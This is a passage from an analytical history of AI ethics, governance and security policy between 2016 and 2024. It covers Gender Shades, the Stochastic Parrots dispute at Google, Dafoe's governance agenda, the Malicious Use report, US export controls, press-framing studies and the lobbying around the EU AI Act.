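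None of this work addresses the objection to scoring itself. In 2018 California legislators considered S.B. 10, a bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores before trial. A coalition that included Black Lives Matter and the prison-abolition group Critical Resistance wanted the courts to stop using scores. It wrote that "a person's freedom should not be reduced to an algorithm" and argued that no tool could account for racial disparities in policing.

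Staff at the Partnership on AI took up the same bill. Microsoft, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership in 2016. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article in The Intercept by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, describes how the staff drafted a statement of minimum requirements for responsible use, including checks on sampling bias, transparency and evaluation after deployment. By his account, he and three colleagues objected that the draft presented scoring as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts opposed detaining anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this was an easy concession, because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold such scores.

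In Deborah Stone's terms, the Partnership treated the harm as inadvertent, while the coalition treated it as the mechanical result of an unjust system. California voters rejected S.B. 10 in a November 2020 referendum. Bail companies paid for much of the campaign against it, so the result is poor evidence that the coalition persuaded the public.

### What Gender Shades measured

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, studied publicly available commercial software that guessed from a photograph of a face whether the person was male or female. Part of the software's weakness did not show up on existing test sets, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland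 and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
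| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only Microsoft's overall figure would not have guessed that the product misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Portraits from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. The two researchers checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of the Microsoft product's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women.

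The researchers sent the companies their results, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31% and 23%, respectively, for the same group. The comparison is unusually good evidence that the first study had an effect, but nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products earlier, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and the named companies knew which test to prepare for.

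Journalists have often misdescribed the study. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, for instance, quotes a news report that described the study as showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women. The software in the study guessed people's sex, whereas police use software that matches a face to a name. Buolamwini and Gebru did cite earlier research that had found police systems less accurate for women, Black people and young adults, but their own figures were only indirect evidence about policing. Nor were the figures a reason to oppose a system that worked equally well for everyone, and an opponent of mass surveillance might fear an accurate system more.

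### Who owned the word "ethics"

In 2018 journalists revealed a series of contested contracts, including Google's work on software for combat zones and Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police. Thousands of technology workers protested, and grassroots campaigns demanded legal limits on some uses of the technology.

The companies responded with principles, software and money. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January 2018, and Google followed in June. Facebook and IBM announced tools to check models for bias. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. Google also set up an ethics council, but cancelled it in April 2019 after a backlash over one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

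There were soon enough statements of this kind to study. Jobin and colleagues' paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from around the world. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but no principle appeared in all. The sources included the telephone company Deutsche Telekom and the trade union federation UNI Global, which could both endorse "fairness" and still want very different laws.

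The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had a harsher name for the companies' activity. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accused them of "ethics washing", by which he meant paying for ethical debate to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Ochigame made the accusation more precise by separating three possible policies:

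- voluntary principles with no law behind them
- moderate laws that require technical adjustments and cost companies little
- laws that restrict or ban a technology

According to Ochigame, technology companies accept either of the first two options and oppose bans, and "ethical AI" research gave that position academic support. Ochigame's evidence came from 14 months of working under Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, who helped steer a $27 million fund for AI ethics. In an email to a financier, Ito complained that members of the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" about pretrial scores.

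The email is good evidence that companies softened particular recommendations. The dates weaken Ochigame's larger claim that a corporate lobby created the field. Hardt and Barocas held their workshop two years before the companies founded the Partnership, and ProPublica published "Machine Bias" some months before. But corporate interest in fairness began earlier. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork led a 2012 paper from Microsoft that arguably began the mathematical study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, but that managers encouraged the work because the company wanted an advertising system free of regulatory problems.

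The companies also had a case, since engineers make design choices long before legislators act, and a published principle gives an employee something to cite when objecting to a product. The Partnership's director told a congressional committee in 2018 that the organization was a source of research on good practice for policymakers. Microsoft also asked for legislation on facial recognition, including tests for bias. Ochigame suspected that large companies liked mild rules because they could afford to comply more easily than small ones, which may be true even if the rules were useful.

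In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and asked universities to debate whether to accept the money and on what conditions. The comparison exposes a conflict of interest but does not prove that funders changed what researchers found. In *Gender Shades*, a Microsoft employee and a student at Ito's Media Lab published embarrassing figures about Microsoft. However, the paper's remedies were better test sets and separate error rates for each group, and a company could adopt both while still selling the product. Corporate money may have influenced findings less than it influenced which remedies got well-funded study.

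### Stochastic Parrots and Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru later moved to Google, where she co-led its ethical AI team. In the autumn of 2020 she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, submitted a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reviewed other people's research and ran no experiment of their own. They made four main arguments:

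- **Energy.** An earlier study had estimated that one way of training a language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people whom climate change harms most are among the least likely to benefit from the models.
- **Data.** Huge datasets are not necessarily diverse. OpenAI collected training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset removed any page containing a word from a list of about 400, which also cut out sites by and for gay and transgender people.
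- **Research effort.** Teams that chase benchmark scores with ever larger models neglect other approaches, including smaller datasets that people can check.
- **Illusion of meaning.** A model predicts likely sequences of words, and readers supply the meaning. They may therefore trust fluent text that is false or abusive.

The central remedy was to budget for documentation and collect only as much data as the team could document. After an audit like Buolamwini and Gebru's, a company is expected to repair a finished product, but this rule would have limited which models a company could build. The limit would have applied to companies like Google, whose search engine already relied on a language model.

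Gebru and Google disagree about the paper's review and whether she resigned. In an email that Platformer published, Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that more than 30 researchers had received it for comment. She said a senior manager ordered her in November to retract it within about a week and did not let her see who had objected. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had given reviewers one day before submitting the paper, when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on efficiency and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming the reviewers, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said on 2 December that Google had forced her out.

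Dean's complaint about efficiency had some basis. The 284 tonnes came from an unusually compute-intensive search for the best model design. The same researchers estimated that training Google's BERT model once produced less than a four-hundredth as much. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and did mention research on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's reasons would justify asking for revisions, but they do not explain an order to retract a paper that the conference was about to review and later accepted.

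More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, and the published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The attempt to suppress the paper failed, because the dispute brought it a far larger audience. But the dispute also showed that Google's ethics researchers needed permission to publish from managers whose products they criticised. Bender warned of a chilling effect, since many leading specialists worked for large technology companies. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded an independent institute with money from charitable foundations. She and Bender later became prominent opponents of the safety field.

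### The remedies and how they have lasted

City councils adopted the strictest remedies. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts banned their own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. The bans applied however accurate the technology was, because the councils considered its use harmful in itself. Washington State took the approach Microsoft had lobbied for. Under a 2020 law, its agencies may use the technology if they publish reports on it and the vendor allows independent tests for bias.

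In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. *Gender Shades* was more than two years old by then. The protests probably explain when the companies acted, and the audits had given critics a case to make, as in John Kingdon's account of policy windows. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex, which it had greatly improved after the first audit.

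Some city bans on facial recognition were later loosened or evaded. New Orleans relaxed its 2020 ban in 2022, when violent crime was rising. In San Francisco, police officers sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches they could not run themselves. Voluntary promises were even weaker. Google's 2018 AI principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which the company dropped in February 2025.

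New York City adopted the best-known audit rule in 2021, several years before Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination. Employers in the city who use automated hiring tools must publish an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, a measure that Chouldechova thought suitable for hiring but hard to justify for predicting crime. An employer with a bad result may keep using the tool. The city began enforcing the rule in July 2023, and New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that enforcement was poor.

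## How governments first took up AI, 2016 to 2022

While American cities were banning facial recognition, national governments were mostly writing strategies. Canada published one in March 2017, and China followed in July with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By February 2019, nearly 20 countries had adopted national plans, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). The plans dealt largely with research, skills and investment. Officials who also wanted to address risk could draw on the safety and ethics framings, or on two others that specialists were now offering, about governance and security.

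### Institutions as the problem

In his research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe separated governance from safety. He wanted researchers to study the institutions around AI developers, because a laboratory that knows how to make its system safe may still lack the time or motive to do so. He asked readers to imagine a company that expects to reach superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody had worked out what such a company should do, or how to keep its rivals from rushing to catch up.

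Dafoe listed four possible catastrophes. Dictators could use automated surveillance and weapons to rule without their soldiers' consent. A great power might start a war because it feared that AI was about to put it at a rival's mercy. AI systems that do not share human values might cause extinction. Or competition might gradually force everyone to give up anything they valued that did not help them compete. He regarded all four as what economists call negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. For example, a company that cuts corners to beat its rivals keeps most of the gains but bears only a small part of the risk.

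His remedies included four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A second would also carry out inspections and rule on breaches, but leave sanctions to states. A third would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would own the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946.

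This version of the governance framing had much the same origins as the safety framing. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that his centre, then almost a dozen people, had grown out of work on superintelligence at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, he thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, which supports British research generally, for funding. He wrote the agenda for people who put extreme risks first, but many lawyers who used the word "governance" at the time were thinking of data protection or product liability.

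Zwetsloot and Dafoe then made the case to a wider audience on Lawfare, a website about national security law. Analysts usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. They objected that both categories focus attention on the person who directly causes the harm, such as a careless engineer or a criminal, and added a third category, structure, for harm that arises from the incentives around a technology. For example, some historians think railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing generals to mobilise at once or not at all, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

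Their best example, a more recent one, was an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators established that it had detected her early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better software would not have removed that pressure. Prosecutors nevertheless cleared Uber of criminal liability and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

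Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a fairly good answer to Deborah Stone's objection that such stories leave nobody obliged to act, at least for problems within one country. Legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of every company at once, although regulators often lack the money and skill. No authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took hope from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States had left the missile treaty in 2002.

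Governments reached one early agreement in May 2019, when 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states. A European expert group had published ethics guidelines a month earlier. The OECD principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20, which includes China, endorsed a version the next month. The principles are not binding and set no testable standard, so they fall short even of Dafoe's weakest model. They also drew on the innovation framing. Schiff quotes an OECD text from that May that recommends trustworthy AI partly as a way to compete in the global marketplace.

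### Criminals, propagandists and hackers

The security framing took two forms, and the first was about misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors included people from universities, OpenAI, a defence think tank and a digital rights group. The paper covered only intentional harm from technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and explicitly left out mass unemployment and races between well-meaning competitors.

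They argued that AI would reduce the work an attack takes. Without it, a fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or study a single victim and write something convincing. AI could do the research and the writing for every victim. More people could then carry out attacks, more often, and against victims who were previously not worth the effort. The authors also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a voice or corrupting the data from which a defender's system learns. They worried about drones, and about surveillance and propaganda, especially in authoritarian states.

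Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to copy the habits of computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the maker before the public. They suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and keeping some systems on central servers where the owner can control who uses them.

OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019. It withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible malicious use, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is good evidence that the idea was taken up, but weaker evidence that the report caused it, because several of the 26 people who wrote the report worked at OpenAI and may have held the same opinion in both places. The 26 included Dafoe, as well as Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. People from one fairly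 small circle had therefore described AI risk in terms of accidents, misuse and structure.

### Rivalry with China

The first organised opposition to military AI came from campaigners who wanted to ban some of it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2013, called for a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its supporters argued that such weapons could not reliably obey the laws of war and that nobody would be held responsible for their mistakes. Governments discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, where any one of them could block a decision. By 2019 they had agreed on 11 guiding principles but no treaty.

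The campaigners opposed anyone having the weapon, while officials in Washington increasingly worried about who would get it first. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners. The 15 commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which stood to gain from more federal spending on AI.

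The commission's final report, published in March 2021, combined both forms of the security framing. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes one part as being about defending the country against AI-related threats and the other as being about winning the technology competition. The commissioners asked for $40 billion for research, which they called "a modest down payment", according to VentureBeat. They also proposed a technology council in the White House and tighter controls on selling chipmaking machines to China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but thought only humans should be able to order the use of nuclear weapons.

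Dafoe had written in 2018 that the national security perspective might become dominant. He feared an arms race, but his reasoning also gave some support to people who wanted to hold China back. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he wrote, the leader should arguably stop its capabilities from spreading. Someone could therefore support export controls out of concern for safety, although China might respond by racing harder.

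### How the press framed AI

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, measured how often the American press used this kind of language. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped to found. They searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 3,207 (2.6%) used at least one of the four frames they studied, and some used more than one.

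| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of vast new wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 0.2% |

The Killer Robots framing was nearly as common as Competition in 2015, when the campaign was active in the media, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues suggest a connection with the campaign, but their search terms allow another explanation. They counted articles that mentioned AI along with "existential risk" or "threat to humanity", so news stories about superintelligence, which were common in the year after Bostrom's book, would have counted as stories about weapons.

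The Competition frame's lead is also less impressive than it looks. The frame covered business rivalry as well as China, and "strategic advantage" was one of its search terms. Three press-release services, which companies use to promote their products, supplied about 30% of its occurrences. The searches also missed articles. In a sample of 250, the researchers found six that used a frame the software had not detected. The same rate across all the articles would mean roughly 3,000 missed, almost as many as the searches found. The database did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal.

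The four frames did not include bias or discrimination, a theme the researchers noticed and proposed for later study. Their count therefore shows that talk of competition outnumbered talk of killer robots, but not whether it outnumbered talk of ethics.

### Whether Congress followed the public

For his study of social media, Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets about AI that he could find from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He then searched each set for words associated with innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

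| Share that used each frame | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag users | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high partly because a long article is more likely than a tweet to contain one of the words, which included "change" and "business".

Schiff wanted to know whether members of Congress talked more about AI when the public did. Two totals that both grow over three years will correlate even if they are unrelated, so he looked mainly at changes from week to week and accounted for each group's recent pattern. He then tested whether Congress posted more than its pattern predicted in the same weeks that hashtag users did.

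The next table shows the changes associated with a typical rise (one standard deviation) in public messages. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if no real link existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | Usual congressional tweets a week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
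| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concluded that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. However, the estimate for ethics is more than half as large as the one for innovation and about equally uncertain, so the data do not clearly show that the public influenced Congress on innovation but not on ethics.

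These figures also compare messages sent in the same week, so they do not show who moved first. When Schiff used only public messages from one to three weeks earlier, the link was no longer significant. A second method, which predicted each group's messages from all three groups' posts in the previous two weeks, gave more support to the idea that the public led. Earlier public messages accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's messages, while Congress's earlier messages accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's. Even a clear lead would not prove that the public influenced Congress, since a product launch might excite people online first and reach legislators a week later.

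Schiff also expected the people who use #AI to be younger, more male, more urban and better educated than Americans in general. In a sample of 1,000 public tweets that he checked by hand, his keywords missed 30% of those about ethics. The ethics keywords also included "threat" and "humanity", so a tweet about Elon Musk's fear of superintelligence could count as ethics.

Almost none of Congress's AI messages mentioned ethics in early 2017, but about half did by the end of 2019. Hashtag users probably didn't cause this change, since they seldom mentioned ethics. Specialists may have reached legislators directly, as Joy Buolamwini did when she testified to a House committee about facial recognition in May 2019.

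### From ethical language to policy

Legislators can tweet without committing to any action. To find out what the government proposed to do, Schiff read 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and labelled the problems, solutions and frames in each paragraph. Ethics appeared in 57 of the documents, nearly as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

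The difference grew as the documents became more specific. Officials tended to put ethics in introductions and mission statements. The problem they mentioned most often was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up about 16% of the problems. Cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training made up 53% of the solutions. Proposals for a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes were so rare that Schiff dropped them from the analysis. Human-level AI and monopoly also fell below his threshold for problems.

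Officials often valued ethics as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that people would be slower to adopt a system they suspected of bias. Schiff did not think this was entirely bad, because an agency can't carry out a vague ideal until it becomes an engineering task. Some military and intelligence bodies were unusually active on ethics, which suggests that the security and ethics framings were not simply opposed.

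He offered three tentative explanations for the gap between language and policy:

- **Acceptable values.** American officials would tolerate a narrow fix for privacy or bias, but not a plan to redistribute wealth or power.
- **Technical feasibility.** Officials preferred problems that engineers seemed able to solve. The Commerce Department reported wide agreement that standards should cover ethics, but doubted that the science was ready.
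- **Missing venues.** Each agency handled the part of the problem that fitted its existing job. The road safety agency could regulate self-driving cars, but no agency was in charge of inequality.

Schiff labelled all the documents himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The White House had selected the documents, nearly all of which came from the executive branch, and they contain little evidence of lobbying or private meetings. His 16 categories of solution did not include export controls, the most forceful AI policy of the period, so his figures cannot explain how that policy came about.

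### Two announcements in October 2022

On 4 October 2022 the White House published its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which said that people should be protected from discriminatory algorithms and able to appeal to a human. Three days later the Commerce Department announced rules requiring companies to get a licence before selling the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making advanced chips, to China. The department cited military uses and human rights abuses. Most of the rules took effect within two weeks.

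| Remedy | Framing behind it | What the US had by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Innovation, security | National AI research institutes; about $52 billion for the chip industry |
| Training | Innovation | A law on AI training for federal purchasing staff |
| Export controls | Security | Binding rules on chips and chipmaking machines |
| Limits on publishing | Security | Voluntary decisions by companies |
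| International standards | Governance | Non-binding OECD principles |
| Algorithmic fairness | Ethics | The Blueprint; a bill on impact assessments that failed to pass in 2019 and again in 2022 |

Schiff's explanations fit this contrast well, although he did not study it. Politicians in both parties wanted to compete with China. Officials could define a banned chip by its speed, but experts still disagreed about how to measure fairness. Measurable limits are also easy to design around, and within weeks Nvidia was selling China a chip that fell just below one of them. Most importantly, a 2018 export control law already gave the Commerce Department the power to act, while the White House science office, which wrote the Blueprint, could not regulate anyone.

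Some of the advice from Schmidt's commission was taken up here, since it had recommended controls on chipmaking machines 19 months earlier. The advice probably had less effect than this suggests, because the Trump administration had been pressing the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced of these machines since about 2019. The commissioners also wanted to keep American chipmaking two generations ahead of China's, but in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the country needed as large a lead as possible.

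Fairness measures could also become binding where an agency had a law to enforce. In June 2022 the Justice Department used the Fair Housing Act of 1968 to make Meta change the software that selected which Facebook users saw housing advertisements.

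## How Europe wrote rights concerns into product law, 2018 to 2026

In 2024 the European Union (EU) passed the AI Act, which is binding, unlike the White House's Blueprint. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission began in June 2018 by appointing a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write ethics guidelines.

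### The missing red lines

Half of the group came from industry. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three from lobby associations. Four members were ethics specialists, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations.

Thomas Metzinger, the critic of "ethics washing", and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and covert AI systems. Metzinger says industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The version published in April 2019 instead tells developers to weigh "tensions" between principles. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, particularly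 blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so only the critics' account of the meetings is on record. But two members with different employers gave that account, and the final text lacks the term, which is good evidence that the industry members got the deletion they wanted.

Ethicists, as well as companies, wanted passages removed. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including systems that become too intelligent to control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and it was reduced to a footnote, which kept the safety framing out of the main text.

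Two months after the red lines were deleted, the same group recommended banning mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act now bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It does not cover weapons, because lawmakers excluded military uses from the start.

### Rights as product requirements

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper proposing binding rules for high-risk AI. A leaked draft had suggested a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition in public places, but the published version left it out. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) reports 1,216 contributions to the public consultation.

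The proposal that followed in April 2021 borrowed its method from EU law on products such as toys and lifts. This choice made legal sense because the EU has clear power to set rules for goods sold across its single market and much less power over policing or welfare. It also settled the causal story by treating discrimination as what Deborah Stone would call an inadvertent harm, a defect that a careful manufacturer could find and fix before sale.

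The political scientist Onur Bakiner analysed 302 papers that companies, campaigners and others submitted in response to the draft. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises his findings. Respondents held conflicting ideas about what AI is, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far law should intervene in scientific debates. They also disagreed with lawmakers about which features of AI should matter for regulation. The study is good evidence that people with many different framings took part in the process, which was open to anyone, but it does not show whose opinions lawmakers adopted.

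The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The examples below come mainly from the European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law.

| Risk tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | Ban |
| High | Sorting CVs; scoring exams; credit scoring; robot-assisted surgery | Checks before sale and duties during use |
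| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No new duties |

Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to go through these steps:

1. The company states what the software is for. Employment is one of eight listed areas, so the software is normally high-risk. The same techniques in a program for sorting holiday photographs would not be.
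2. It assesses the risks, examines its training data for bias, writes technical documentation and gives users a way to oversee and override the software.
3. It carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking that the product meets the legal requirements. For recruitment software the company does this itself. Some biometric systems and many physical products need an outside assessor.
4. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the software in an EU database. It may then sell it.

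The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. Technical standards written by two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the detail, and authorities presume that a company following the official standards has complied. Gilbert + Tobin's *Lessons from Europe's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which summarises a paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that such bodies usually rely on employees of large technology companies and that civil society participates little. An engineering committee may end up choosing between conflicting measures of fairness like those in the COMPAS dispute, which is partly a moral decision.

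### What product law could and could not do

Unlike New York's audit law, the AI Act forbids companies from selling high-risk products that fail its requirements, and authorities can order those products off the market. The Act's bans go further because they apply no matter how accurate a system is.

However, the law mainly regulates the relationship between manufacturers and inspectors, and gives a minor role to the people AI systems are used to assess. The 2021 proposal gave these people no right to complain. The final Act lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach, and gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions. Consumer groups can also sue under a separate EU law on collective actions, but that law protects consumers, so it is poorly suited to job applicants or people claiming benefits.

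A complaint must also allege a breach. The American coalition that wanted courts to stop scoring defendants objected to the practice itself, not to a particular defect, and a European group with a similar objection to a lawful system would have no breach to report. The conformity assessment also does not cover whether an employer should have this much power over applicants, or whether too few companies control the technology.

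During the final negotiations, lawmakers let manufacturers avoid even these duties if they decide for themselves that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations called this a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's legal service also objected. Lawmakers kept the exemption, though a manufacturer that uses it must document its reasons and register the system.

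### Models with no fixed use

Sorting systems by use left general-purpose models, which can draft a poem or rank job applicants, without a risk tier. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote it for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU and obtained the minutes through freedom of information requests.

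The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar meeting, asked the EU in August 2021 to bring general-purpose systems into the law. That November a Council draft introduced the term, but mainly to exempt such systems. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, then proposed duties for their makers. Google replied that some of the high-risk rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice", and Microsoft saw no need for a section on the subject. In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some high-risk rules to these systems, but left the details to the Commission.

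In June 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", the broad models on which other products run. Their makers would have had to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy.

Lobbyists were active throughout this period. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures are strong evidence of industry's access to officials. The group also published position papers that companies sent to national governments that autumn, so their requests can be compared with the law.

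| Request | Company | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Developers may test their own models |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Risk testing for those models; paperwork and copyright duties for most others |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google | Tier kept |
| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Developers must publish a summary of training content |
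| Apply the duty to disclose AI only to images, audio and video | Microsoft | Chatbots must also identify themselves as AI |

The companies therefore got some of their wording adopted and lost several points outright. Even where the adopted wording matches their requests, this is not clear evidence that they influenced it. Microsoft's request to cover only the most capable models is dated 13 October, when negotiators were already considering a special tier. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign of inside knowledge, which is plausible, but the timing also suggests that Microsoft was following the negotiators on this point.

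### France, Germany and Italy intervene

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames the reversal on visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

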